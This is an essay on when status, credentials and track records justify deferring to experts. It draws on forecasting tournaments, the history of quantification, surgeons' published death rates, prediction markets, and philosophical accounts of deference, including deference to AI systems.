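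Chess players also meet both conditions. The rules stay the same, every game ends in a result, and strong players have played and studied thousands of games. Status in chess also closely reflects a player's track record, because ratings rise and fall with results. Someone who believes a grandmaster about a chess position is relying on that record, knowingly or not.

A political commentator's work meets neither condition well. Wars and revolutions are rare, and each differs from the last in ways that may matter. The outcome can take years, and by then people may disagree about what the commentator predicted. Commentators do get fast feedback on which columns people read and share, so they may become expert at writing popular columns.

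But the two conditions apply to intuition, and experts can also reason from facts that other people don't know. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Forecasters gave the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power and, in 1997, that various borders would change. Although nobody gets rapid feedback on questions like these, specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). Both groups were well calibrated. The specialists' advantage was almost entirely in discrimination, meaning that they were better at picking out the countries that would go on to test a bomb.

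Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others. This may be because specialists can track the reactors or centrifuges that a bomb programme needs, while border changes often result from unexpected wars. There were only 15 proliferation specialists and nine border specialists, so even the nuclear result needs repeating. But the nuclear result supports Tetlock and colleagues' complaint, in the same paper, that reviewers keen to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts in the 2005 book had done.

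### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI are a more recent test of the same kind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. Some were specialists in those subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the scores for the first 38 questions whose answers are known. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

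| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The specialists were more optimistic in both areas, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology. For example, the specialists' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

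The educated members of the public whom the institute also surveyed did far worse, trailing the typical participant by as much as someone at the 3rd percentile of a group trails someone in the middle. This fits the results for Tetlock's undergraduates. People who know a subject or have a good forecasting record are much more accurate than the general public, but among such people, credentials are a poor guide to who is most accurate. Simple rules again did well. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

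Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 volunteers, many of them early in AI careers, who predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They guessed too high on a software engineering test (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%). Their biggest miss was the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they put at $16 billion even though they expected unusually fast AI progress. It reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

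Epoch AI also mentions that Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came 3rd and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. This is some evidence that a reputation earned by forecasting goes with accuracy, though it is only two cases.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts expect far less of AI than the leaders of AI companies do. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the public expects slower progress than the experts do, as do superforecasters when they disagree with the experts. Nobody can score most of these forecasts yet. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the institute has begun repeating some questions, so readers will also be able to see who changes their mind and when.

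If forecasters keep underestimating AI, the company leaders' predictions may prove the most accurate. Premise 2 would lead one to discount those predictions, because the leaders have high status, sound very sure and profit when others believe them. The premise is therefore not a reason to believe the opposite of whatever confident, eminent people predict.

### Bad luck and bad reasoning

Forecasters can also score badly even when they reason well. Dorst imagines an urn of 100 coins, 60 with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone is about to draw one coin at random and toss it ten times. The right probability of heads for each toss is 60%, but the coin will land heads either every time or never. A forecaster who reasons perfectly will therefore say 60% for each toss and be badly miscalibrated whichever coin is drawn.

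The same thing can happen whenever many predictions depend on one unknown fact. The four AI questions in the table seem to be an example. The pace of improvement in language models after 2022 affected all of them, so one surprise could have made all four forecasts wrong, and they should count as closer to one error than four. Tetlock's results would be harder to explain this way, because his experts answered thousands of questions about different countries over many years.

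Dorst also points out that people always look overconfident if someone gathers only the answers they got wrong, because they must have given each of those answers some credence and none was true. A magazine's list of the year's worst predictions is selected this way, so it would make even a perfectly rational pundit look foolish. Dorst advises researchers to work out how miscalibrated a rational person would be on a given test before judging the people who took it.

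That is fair to forecasters, but an honest mistake misleads listeners as much as one made out of vanity. The reason for a bad score matters to listeners mainly when they decide how far to trust the next forecast. They have no reason to discount a forecaster who was unlucky on one coin toss, but they do have reason to discount one who habitually says 90% when they should say 70%. Telling the two apart takes many forecasts on unrelated questions, and hardly any pundits have supplied them.

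### When nobody can check

Some judgments can't be scored for accuracy because the correct answer never becomes known. *Psychological elitism* (Mitchell and Tetlock, 2025) discusses psychologists who hold that people don't know the real causes of their own opinions. Suppose a voter from a racial minority opposes affirmative action and says this is because race should play no part in how people are treated. A psychologist might answer that the voter is unconsciously defending a system that harms them. Nobody can look up the true cause to check who is right. The psychologist's own theory also implies that unconscious motives may be distorting the psychologist's judgment.

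Mitchell and Tetlock argue that deference is justified when the qualities that give people their status also help them understand the matter, as when a lawyer advises on how to set up a company. They add that nobody owes deference to people with status who cannot demonstrate that they are better at the task in question. Where no one can demonstrate this, they recommend starting from "epistemic parity", or giving the psychologist's explanation and the voter's equal consideration. Evidence can then gradually favour one over the other. Mitchell and Tetlock have a long-running dispute with some of the researchers they criticise, so they are hardly neutral, but that doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

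Parity seems right for the voter, who at least has some access to their own reasons. But requiring a demonstration seems too strict as a general rule. Few clients have seen any test of how well lawyers set up companies, yet most would be wise to consult one. People can also use an expert's record on questions with known answers as indirect evidence of how reliable the expert is on questions without them. A historian whose claims about the archives check out has earned some trust on matters the archives can't settle.

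Past accuracy is also a limited guide to whom to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks much as everyone else did, so knowing their scores would not have helped someone decide whose estimates to believe.

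## Numbers as a replacement for status, and resistance to being measured

Everyone in these tournaments agreed to be scored by someone else. Few columnists or lawyers ever have, partly because people with status resist it, according to premise 3. The historian Steven Shapin described a time when a man's rank was a reason to believe him, and another historian, Theodore Porter, asked why some professions later had to produce numbers instead.

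### A gentleman's word

The founders of the Royal Society, a scientific club in seventeenth-century London, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, usually translated "on no man's word". In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Shapin argued that they couldn't live up to it, because nobody had time to repeat every experiment and they had to decide whose reports to believe. According to Keith Thomas's summary of Shapin in the London Review of Books, people assumed that merchants lied for profit and that the poor weren't independent enough to speak freely. A gentleman had money of his own, and anyone who called him a liar risked a duel. People therefore took rank as evidence of honesty more than of skill. A confident manner was weaker evidence, because tricksters could also seem confident.

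People without rank could get people of higher rank to vouch for them. When Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, saw swarms of tiny animals in pond water through his microscope, he got eight prominent locals, mostly clergymen and lawyers, to vouch for him. They had no technical expertise, but they had the social position he lacked.

Thomas thinks Shapin goes beyond the evidence. One of Shapin's examples is Robert Boyle, a rich experimenter famous for his courtesy. A mathematician told Boyle that pewter bottles came up from deep water with their sides crushed, while common divers said they felt no extra weight there. Boyle believed the mathematician. Shapin takes this as typical of a gentlemanly culture that discounted the word of ordinary people, but Thomas points out that Boyle gave plausible reasons and was right. Writers of the time also associated honesty with simple people as often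 as with grand ones, and courtiers were notorious flatterers.

Shapin also suggests that Boyle avoided mathematics partly because it was bad manners, since a proof leaves no room for tactful compromise. Thomas notes that Boyle never quite made this argument. Boyle's stated reason was that air and water vary too much from place to place for exact laws.

### Rules for people who aren't trusted

Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) covers a later period, in which officials and professionals had to justify themselves to strangers. He argues that professions adopt strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them, and rely on their own judgment when their standing is secure. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he suggests defining an elite as the people allowed to use discretion in matters of public interest, which would make having to show one's working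 a sign of weak standing.

His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. At first this changed little, because the congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and didn't check the arithmetic closely. But the programme grew enormously, and so did the opposition. Electricity companies said that the Corps overvalued hydropower because it ignored how demand varies over the day. Railways, which stood to lose freight to canals, made the Corps explain how it had estimated the traffic. The companies and railways won few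 of these disputes, but they made it hard for the Corps to keep relying on its own discretion.

The Corps's worst fight was with another government agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was supposed to depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control, but each agency measured benefits in its own way and they got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, the government moved towards uniform methods and increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them.

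Victorian actuaries, who work out whether an insurer can pay its future claims, successfully resisted similar pressure. Life insurance in the 1840s was full of frauds and failures. According to the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004), none of the 47 companies that provisionally registered to sell it in 1845 existed in 1887. In 1853 a parliamentary committee asked how anyone could be sure of an insurer's accounts. Samuel Ingall replied, "I think the best security is the character of the parties giving them." William Farr assured the same committee that "actuaries are gentlemen", an appeal to social status that Boyle's contemporaries would have understood.

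The actuaries also made a better argument, that a single method of calculation imposed by the state might produce "uniform errors" (*book review trust in numbers*, 2024). If every insurer had to use the same table of death rates and the table was wrong, they could all run short of money together. Jerome Ravetz, in *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), describes another argument that was more convenient for the actuaries. They claimed that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly, so it would be better to regulate insurers through private understandings.

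American accountants made a similar plea for professional judgment in the 1920s and 1930s, and they largely lost. Porter attributes this to their weaker position. One could object that he chose this explanation after seeing who won. If a profession's standing is judged by whether it kept its discretion, no case could disprove the theory. The Corps is a stronger case because its methods changed after its rivals challenged it.

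Porter's theory is also about fixed rules, not numbers in general. High-energy physicists use numbers constantly, but Ravetz reports that in Porter's account they rely heavily on personal assessments of one another. Fixed rules let an outsider check how the Corps calculated a ratio of benefits to costs, but they don't provide a track record, because the ratio is a forecast. Checking its accuracy would mean comparing the predicted benefits with the real ones years later.

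### What someone at the top stands to lose

Porter's actuaries wanted to keep their discretion, but he doesn't say that they feared a bad result. *High Status Eschews Quantification of Performance*, a 2023 blog post, claims that high-status people avoid being measured because they do fear one. It draws on an interview with Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Habryka's example is a hospital that refuses to let researchers study which of its doctors are better than others. Senior doctors who do well in such a study only keep their position, while those who do badly may lose it. Since none of them is completely sure of doing well, they all risk a loss with no chance of a gain.

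The table gives invented numbers for how much status each person would gain or lose.

| | Good score | Bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor at the top | 0 | −6 |
| Newcomer | +6 | −1 |

Suppose the top doctor has a 90% chance of a good score and the newcomer has a 30% chance. The top doctor can expect to lose 0.6 points (0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 6), while the newcomer can expect to gain 1.1 (0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1). So the better doctor opposes the study and the newcomer favours it. If this is how things work, a refusal to be scored is very weak evidence that someone is bad at their job, because excellent people at the top would refuse too.

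The result depends on a good score being worth nothing to the top doctor. One reply to the post points out that a doctor may be admired in an underrated hospital, and would then gain status in the wider profession if the hospital's results turned out to be good. If a good score were worth even one point, the top doctor would gain on average from being measured whenever the chance of a good score was above six in seven, or about 86%. The doctor in the example should then welcome the study, and a refusal would start to look suspicious.

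The table also assumes that doctors lose nothing by refusing to be measured. If patients thought less of doctors who refused, the best doctors would have a reason to agree, and those who still refused would look worse. The post mentions a "general lack of customers demanding track records", and this may matter more than anything high-status people do, since columnists, for example, don't need to resist being scored if their readers never ask for it.

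The post's historical examples are uneven. Its Ignaz Semmelweis example shows the rejection of a finding rather than resistance to measurement. In the post's account, Semmelweis found that 10% of mothers died in one Vienna maternity clinic and 4% in another, and traced the difference to doctors who came from autopsies without washing their hands. Some doctors took offence at the idea that a gentleman's hands could be dirty. But the clinics had recorded the deaths, as the post partly acknowledges when it calls the survival of the numbers surprising.

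Several people replied to the post by citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. A programmer said that if managers counted lines of code, engineers would write more lines. Even forecasting scores have this problem. If people can choose their questions, they will choose easy ones, and those who have made only a few forecasts will often top the rankings by luck. Status may be harder to game in some cases, because it can reflect things a metric leaves out. A surgeon who turns away risky patients will have a better death rate, but colleagues may notice and think less of them. But people have always gamed status too. Wintroub (2019), in *The pharmakon of 'If'*, describes the courtesy manuals that taught Boyle's contemporaries how to behave like gentlemen.

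Another reply came from someone with a high score on LessWrong, where users vote on one another's posts. They would benefit if funders awarded research grants by that score, but they thought it a bad idea because everyone would start writing for votes. They concluded that people at the top are happy with numbers on which they already do well, but resist any new standard, numerical or not, on which they might do worse. This version of the argument seems better because it explains why chess grandmasters don't campaign against ratings.

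### Surgeons' death rates

Heart surgery is a good test of both whether numbers can replace status and whether experts resist being measured, because heart surgeons have great prestige and their worst failures are easy to count. Surgeons began recording their own results in the 1950s and 1960s in order to improve, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). About 95% of American heart surgery programmes now contribute to a national database.

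Surgeons have resisted letting the public see their individual results. In one questionnaire cited in *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, 90% of heart and chest surgeons wanted data on each surgeon collected but not published. When the British surgeons' society reported on individuals in 2003, it said only whether each one met its standard, without giving exact death rates. As *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* explains, surgeons could meet the standard by falling within the 99.99% confidence interval of the national average, so a surgeon could be a good deal worse than average and still pass. *The Guardian* then used freedom of information law to get death rates from hospitals and published them.

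Surgeons with little status to lose feel much the same, so the asymmetric-loss argument may not fully explain this, though it seems to fit. *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* reports that 55% of trainees opposed and 23% favoured publishing individual surgeons' death rates, while 89% favoured publishing hospitals' rates. Only 44 trainees answered, 17% of those asked.

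They may have had a statistical reason for the distinction. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* reports an average death rate of 1.68% after coronary bypass among 614 surgeons in five US states. A surgeon who does 100 of these operations at exactly that risk has about an 18% chance of losing nobody and a 9% chance of losing four or more, so luck alone could make the surgeon look superb or dangerous. Luck affects a hospital's death rate less because a hospital does more operations. The study also found almost no correlation between surgeons' death rates and their online ratings, which averaged 4.4 out of 5. Patients therefore learn very little about survival from these ratings, although half the surgeons had four reviews or fewer. Colleagues' opinions may be a better guide.

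The best evidence on gaming comes from New York and Pennsylvania, which began publishing death rates for bypass surgery in the early 1990s. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) examined whether these report cards led surgeons to avoid sick patients. They used Medicare records for elderly patients across the country from 1987 to 1994, and measured how sick patients had been by what hospitals spent on them in the year before. Their comparison group was everyone admitted with a heart attack, because a heart attack is an emergency and surgeons have less control over who is admitted than over who gets bypass surgery.

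| Change in earlier hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but the group selected for bypass surgery became healthier in the two states with report cards. Among bypass patients, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, which would have looked like better care to anyone who saw only the results for that operation. Dranove and colleagues followed all heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery, and found that the sicker ones were doing worse. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. Healthier patients got more bypasses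 and benefited only slightly.

Dranove and colleagues made the asymmetric-loss argument twenty years before the blog post. They explain that a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while an equally lucky run helps much less, so a cautious surgeon avoids patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. But in their version this applies to surgeons of any rank, and publishing outcomes creates the incentive. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons admitted to accepting only healthier candidates because of report cards, which is close to a textbook case of Goodhart's law.

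The report cards did some good. Teaching hospitals, which are probably better on average, took on a larger share of the severe cases. The study covers at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues warn that publication could still be beneficial in the long run, for instance by changing who practises surgery. Leivaditis and colleagues, with two more decades of research to draw on, conclude that public reporting has modestly improved some outcomes but still leads providers to avoid risky patients.

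Publishing surgeons' scores also hasn't done much to change whom patients trust. Heart surgeons' scores are public in several places, but *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a study of British heart surgery, cites evidence that patients generally don't use published results when making decisions. This is a problem for premise 3, which assumes that the gap between standing and accuracy stays hidden because scores do.

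### Prediction markets since 2023

The 2023 post gives another example, prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a party wins the Senate. A price of 80 cents means traders collectively think the chance is about 80%. According to the post, such markets "have been adopted in neither governments nor companies", partly because their legal status in the US was uncertain and partly because they threaten the reputations of pundits, whose forecasts, as Tetlock found, are often poor.

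Public betting has grown greatly since then. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, a Pew Research Center analysis of the two main markets, puts trading on the 2026 US midterm elections at $2.7 billion. That was less than the $8.5 billion traded on the 2024 elections, but people had already put roughly $3 billion into markets on the 2028 elections. A photograph accompanying *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion* (Grigera Naón, 2026) shows the Senate odds on billboards in Times Square.

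Pundits haven't stopped prediction markets, if they ever wanted to. A columnist can't keep strangers from betting on an election the way a hospital can refuse to hand over its records. But the post was about governments and companies using markets for their own decisions, and bets on elections don't show that this has changed. A chief executive who doesn't want employees betting on whether a project will finish on time can choose not to set up the market.

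The markets' record is respectable but not outstanding. They correctly favoured the Democrats in the midterms, with a few surprises (Reuters, *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*, 2026). A *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that for most of the race they did no better than statistical forecasts based on polls and other indicators. They did better close to election day, when the polls were out of date. Earlier in the year they had failed to predict election results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections*, 2026), but a few upsets don't show that the odds were wrong.

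Prediction markets also don't score pundits, because nobody can compare a price of 80 cents with a columnist's "could". But a reader who wants a probability can now get one from a market, at least on questions that enough people want to bet on.

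## When deferring can stand in for one's own calculation

A voter who sees a prediction market price of 80 cents for an election outcome can put the chance of that outcome at 80% without reading any polls. If the market reflects better information than the voter has, copying the price will probably be more accurate than working out an estimate. Philosophers have tried to state exactly when such copying is rational. Their principles are most useful to people who already know whom to trust, and much of the disagreement about deference is about how to choose whom to trust.

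### Taking over an expert's probability

The simplest principle is that if an expert's probability for something is x, then mine should be x too. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates it with a local weather forecaster. If she gives a 60% chance of rain, someone who defers to her completely will also believe that the chance is 60%. With P for the deferring person's probabilities, and a vertical bar for "given that":

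P(rain | the forecaster's probability for rain is x) = x

Anyone who reasons this way assumes that the forecaster has all the relevant information they have and draws the right conclusions from it. Either assumption can fail. The forecaster might be drunk and draw the wrong conclusions. Or she might lack information, as in Elga's other example, where Elga has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance at 5%. Elga shouldn't copy her estimate, but he can still use what she knows about the weather by adopting the probability she would give if someone told her about the seeding.

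Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, people should conclude that she had gone mad. People also can't be certain that they picked a good forecaster.

Nobody can consistently apply the simple principle to all the opinions of an expert who doubts herself, as *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains. Suppose a forecaster is only 80% sure that her probabilities are the best ones to follow. Anyone who assumes that hers are the best must, under that assumption, be 100% certain that they are. But copying all her opinions would mean being only 80% certain of it.

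Dorst and colleagues show that an obvious repair is too weak, because it permits deference to someone who is reliably wrong. The repair is to ask what the forecaster would think if she learned that her probabilities were the best ones, much as Elga asks what she would think if she knew about the seeding. Where either A or B is true, for example, an adviser might always give the true one a probability of only 20%. If she learned that her probabilities were the best ones, she could work out which was true, so the repaired principle allows people to defer to her, even though anyone who let her place their bets would lose every time.

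Dorst and colleagues instead propose defining deference to an expert as preferring to make any decision using the expert's probabilities rather than one's own, while keeping one's own goals. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert can have doubts. Suppose an adviser gives A a probability of 90% when A is true, and gives B 80% when B is true. Someone who thinks A and B equally likely should let this adviser bet for them, because her probabilities are always closer to the truth than 50%.

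They prove that this condition is equivalent to two others. The first is that people who learn that the expert's estimate is at least some amount should make their own at least that high. If they learn that a forecaster expects 10 millimetres of rain or more, they should expect at least 10 millimetres too. The second is that people must expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than their own under every scoring method that rewards honest estimates, not just the Brier score.

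Most deference is limited to one subject. *Local Trust*, an essay on the same theory, gives the example of using the Weather Service's probabilities for decisions that depend on the weather, and one's own for everything else. Within a subject, it can even make sense to hand decisions to a forecaster who is slightly miscalibrated. Dorst and colleagues give an abstract example, adapted here to rain. Suppose it rains on half of all days. On a quarter of days the forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain, and it always rains. On another quarter she says 0%, and it never does. On the remaining days she says 60%, and it rains half the time.

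The simple principle fails for this forecaster, because anyone who knows her record should believe 50% when she says 60%. But her Brier score is 0.13, compared with 0.25 for someone who knows only the overall rate and says 50% every day. That person would do better to let her decide when to take an umbrella, and better still if they first corrected her 60% to 50%.

These principles all start from what a person already expects of an expert. Elga says he has no general answer to how one should judge forecasters, dentists or gossipy neighbours, because the right way differs so much from one field to another.

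### How much status reveals

Suppose one in five advisers is accurate, meaning that following their advice would beat a client's own judgment. Half of the accurate advisers have high status, and so do 40% of the inaccurate ones. Out of 100 advisers, 10 accurate ones and 32 inaccurate ones therefore have high status. A client who picks a high-status adviser at random has a 10 in 42 chance, or about 24%, of getting an accurate one, compared with 20% when picking at random from all advisers.

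These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how status can help a client choose between two advisers and still be a poor reason to defer to either. A client who has to hire someone should prefer a high-status adviser, since only 17% of the low-status advisers are accurate. A client who could also decide alone should usually do that, because about three in four of the high-status advisers would do worse than the client.

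How strongly high status indicates accuracy depends on how much more common it is among accurate advisers than among inaccurate ones. Here the ratio is 50 to 40, or 1.25, so learning that an adviser has high status multiplies the odds of accuracy by 1.25, from 1:4 to 1.25:4. If 80% of accurate advisers and 20% of inaccurate ones pass a scored test, learning that an adviser passed multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance of accuracy from 20% to 50%.

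A client would need six independent signs, each as informative as status, to learn almost as much as the test reveals. But such signs are seldom independent. An adviser's prize may have led to a professorship, which then led to a newspaper column, so a client who counts all three may be counting one committee's opinion three times.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

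A novice can listen to the experts' arguments, but these rest largely on claims that only a specialist can check. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. But a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

Another approach is to count how many other experts agree with each side. This fails if the experts copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, a thousand followers add nothing, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. More precisely, if X believes a claim, then Y's agreement is extra evidence for it only if:

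P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false)

Suppose Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. The novice then learns nothing from Y's agreement, even though Y sometimes dissents. If Y instead agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 30% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement triples the odds that the claim is true. Y can provide this kind of evidence even after reading X's reasons. If Y checks them for mistakes and finds none, that supports the claim, because Y might have found one.

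Novices can also ask what other experts think of the two rivals, or look at the rivals' credentials. Goldman points out that credentials are also a form of agreement, since examiners award degrees to people who have learned the methods and facts the examiners accept. If a whole field is mistaken, a degree in it may only show that the holder has learned the field's mistakes.

Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap could arise because companies fund studies of drugs that already look promising, but the gap is large enough to make a reader cautious. This evidence is less useful if both experts have something to gain. An outsider will also struggle to see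 a bias that everyone in a field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding.

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check that record because claims that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to judge later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look and see. Similarly, people who can't repair a car can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has finished.

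Novices can rarely get the records they need. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right. Goldman's partial solution is that experts with proven records can train and vouch for others, which gives novices some reason to trust credentials and to consider how many experts hold an opinion. On this account, reputation is good evidence when the people who confer it have looked at results or relied on others who did. This evidence weakens with each step away from the results, since some excellent experts are poor teachers or careless examiners.

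### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about whether a patient who has found a good doctor should still give weight to their own opinion. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons. On the rival "total evidence" view, people should add the authority's judgment to the reasons they already have, even if it greatly outweighs them. Lange sets out the main argument for replacement, which is based on track records. If the doctor is right more often than the patient, any compromise between their opinions risks making the patient less accurate than full deference would.

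For yes-or-no questions, deferring to an expert often leads to the same choice as weighing the expert's opinion against one's own. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time, a patient is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right 86% of the time, so a patient who weighs the two opinions correctly will always side with the doctor. When they agree, they are right 93% of the time. Adding the patient's opinion never changes the decision, but it makes the patient's confidence more accurate.

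Estimates of a quantity are different, because people can settle on something in between. Imagine a homeowner and a builder who each estimate how many weeks a renovation will take. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The homeowner's error variance, which is the average squared error, is 4, so a typical miss is about two weeks. If the builder's error variance is v and the homeowner gives the builder's estimate a weight of w, then:

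Combined error variance = (1 − w)² × 4 + w² × v

The homeowner believes v is 1. The best weight on the builder is then 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and the combined error variance is 0.8, lower than either person's alone. But the homeowner may have misjudged the builder, whose error variance might really be 9. The table shows the combined error variance in both cases (lower is better).

| Weight on the builder | If the builder's error variance is 1 | If it is 9 |
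|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 31% | 2.01 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 5.92 |
| 100% | 1 | 9 |

If the builder is as bad as in the last column, giving them 80% of the weight is worse than ignoring them. The best weight would then be about 31%, which is still above zero because the builder's mistakes partly cancel out the homeowner's.

A homeowner who can't tell which column applies has good reason to weight the builder's estimate and their own equally, which beats ignoring the builder in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, equal weighting gives an average error variance of 2.25, compared with 3.36 for giving the builder 80% of the weight and 5 for using the builder's estimate alone. Uncertainty about an adviser is therefore a reason to give them less weight, but usually not to ignore them.

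The table's result, which favours adding reasons over replacing them, depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the builder's error variance is 1 and the homeowner makes the same error plus an extra one with a variance of 3. The homeowner's total error variance is still 4, but their estimate now adds nothing useful to the builder's. The best weight on the builder is 100%, and the 80% weight raises the error variance from 1 to 1.12. So Zagzebski's view gives the right answer when the authority already has all of a person's evidence and handles it better, while the total evidence view gives a better one when the person knows something that the authority doesn't.

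Lange applies both views to AI systems that have a much better record than their users on some subject. The argument for replacement looks even stronger for these systems, since they can be more accurate than human experts and don't get tired. But Lange thinks the objections also become stronger. Users who are impressed by a system's record may assume that its answer already reflects everything they know. They may also miss warning signs, because an AI system often shows none of the hesitation or inconsistency that can reveal when a human is struggling. A doctor who replaces their own reading of a scan with a system's unexplained verdict no longer has any reasons to examine. This last objection applies less obviously to LLMs, which readily supply reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

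Lange's solution is to defer strongly to a proven system by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human expert or another AI system with a similar record disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

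Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but it is close to replacement, because the user simply defers outside these four situations. That may be sensible, since the fourth exception covers cases where the homeowner knows something the builder doesn't, and otherwise the homeowner may have little to add. People who use an LLM can often supply the missing fact and ask again, as Elga should do with his forecaster after seeding the clouds. The third exception is a useful warning, but agreement between two systems may be weak evidence if their developers trained them on much the same text.

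Lange also argues that professionals who keep reasoning for themselves will stay skilled enough to notice when an AI system fails. This could justify some independent work even when it doesn't improve the immediate answer. In 2025, Lange thought few AI systems would easily meet the conditions for this kind of deference, and that narrow, clinically tested systems for reading medical images came closest.

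### How modest to be

Elga argues that if you regard someone as your equal on a subject, you should give their conclusion as much weight as your own. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish and disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right, the disagreement alone would give that friend evidence of being the better judge, which Elga thinks is absurd.

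The equal weight view seems to require people to give up their opinions on nearly everything controversial. Elga denies this, partly because people who disagree about politics or morality usually disagree about many connected questions too, and so don't regard one another as equals to begin with.

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, defends a more demanding position called epistemic modesty. In a 2018 public discussion with Oliver Habryka, he said that people should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would believe, and should give their own impression no more weight than that of anyone equally well informed. Suppose a friend spends two hours online and concludes that Iraq has no chemical weapons, while specialists have studied the question for years. Lewis would hardly change his mind because of the friend's conclusion, and he asks why the same two hours of research should count for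 more if he had done it himself.

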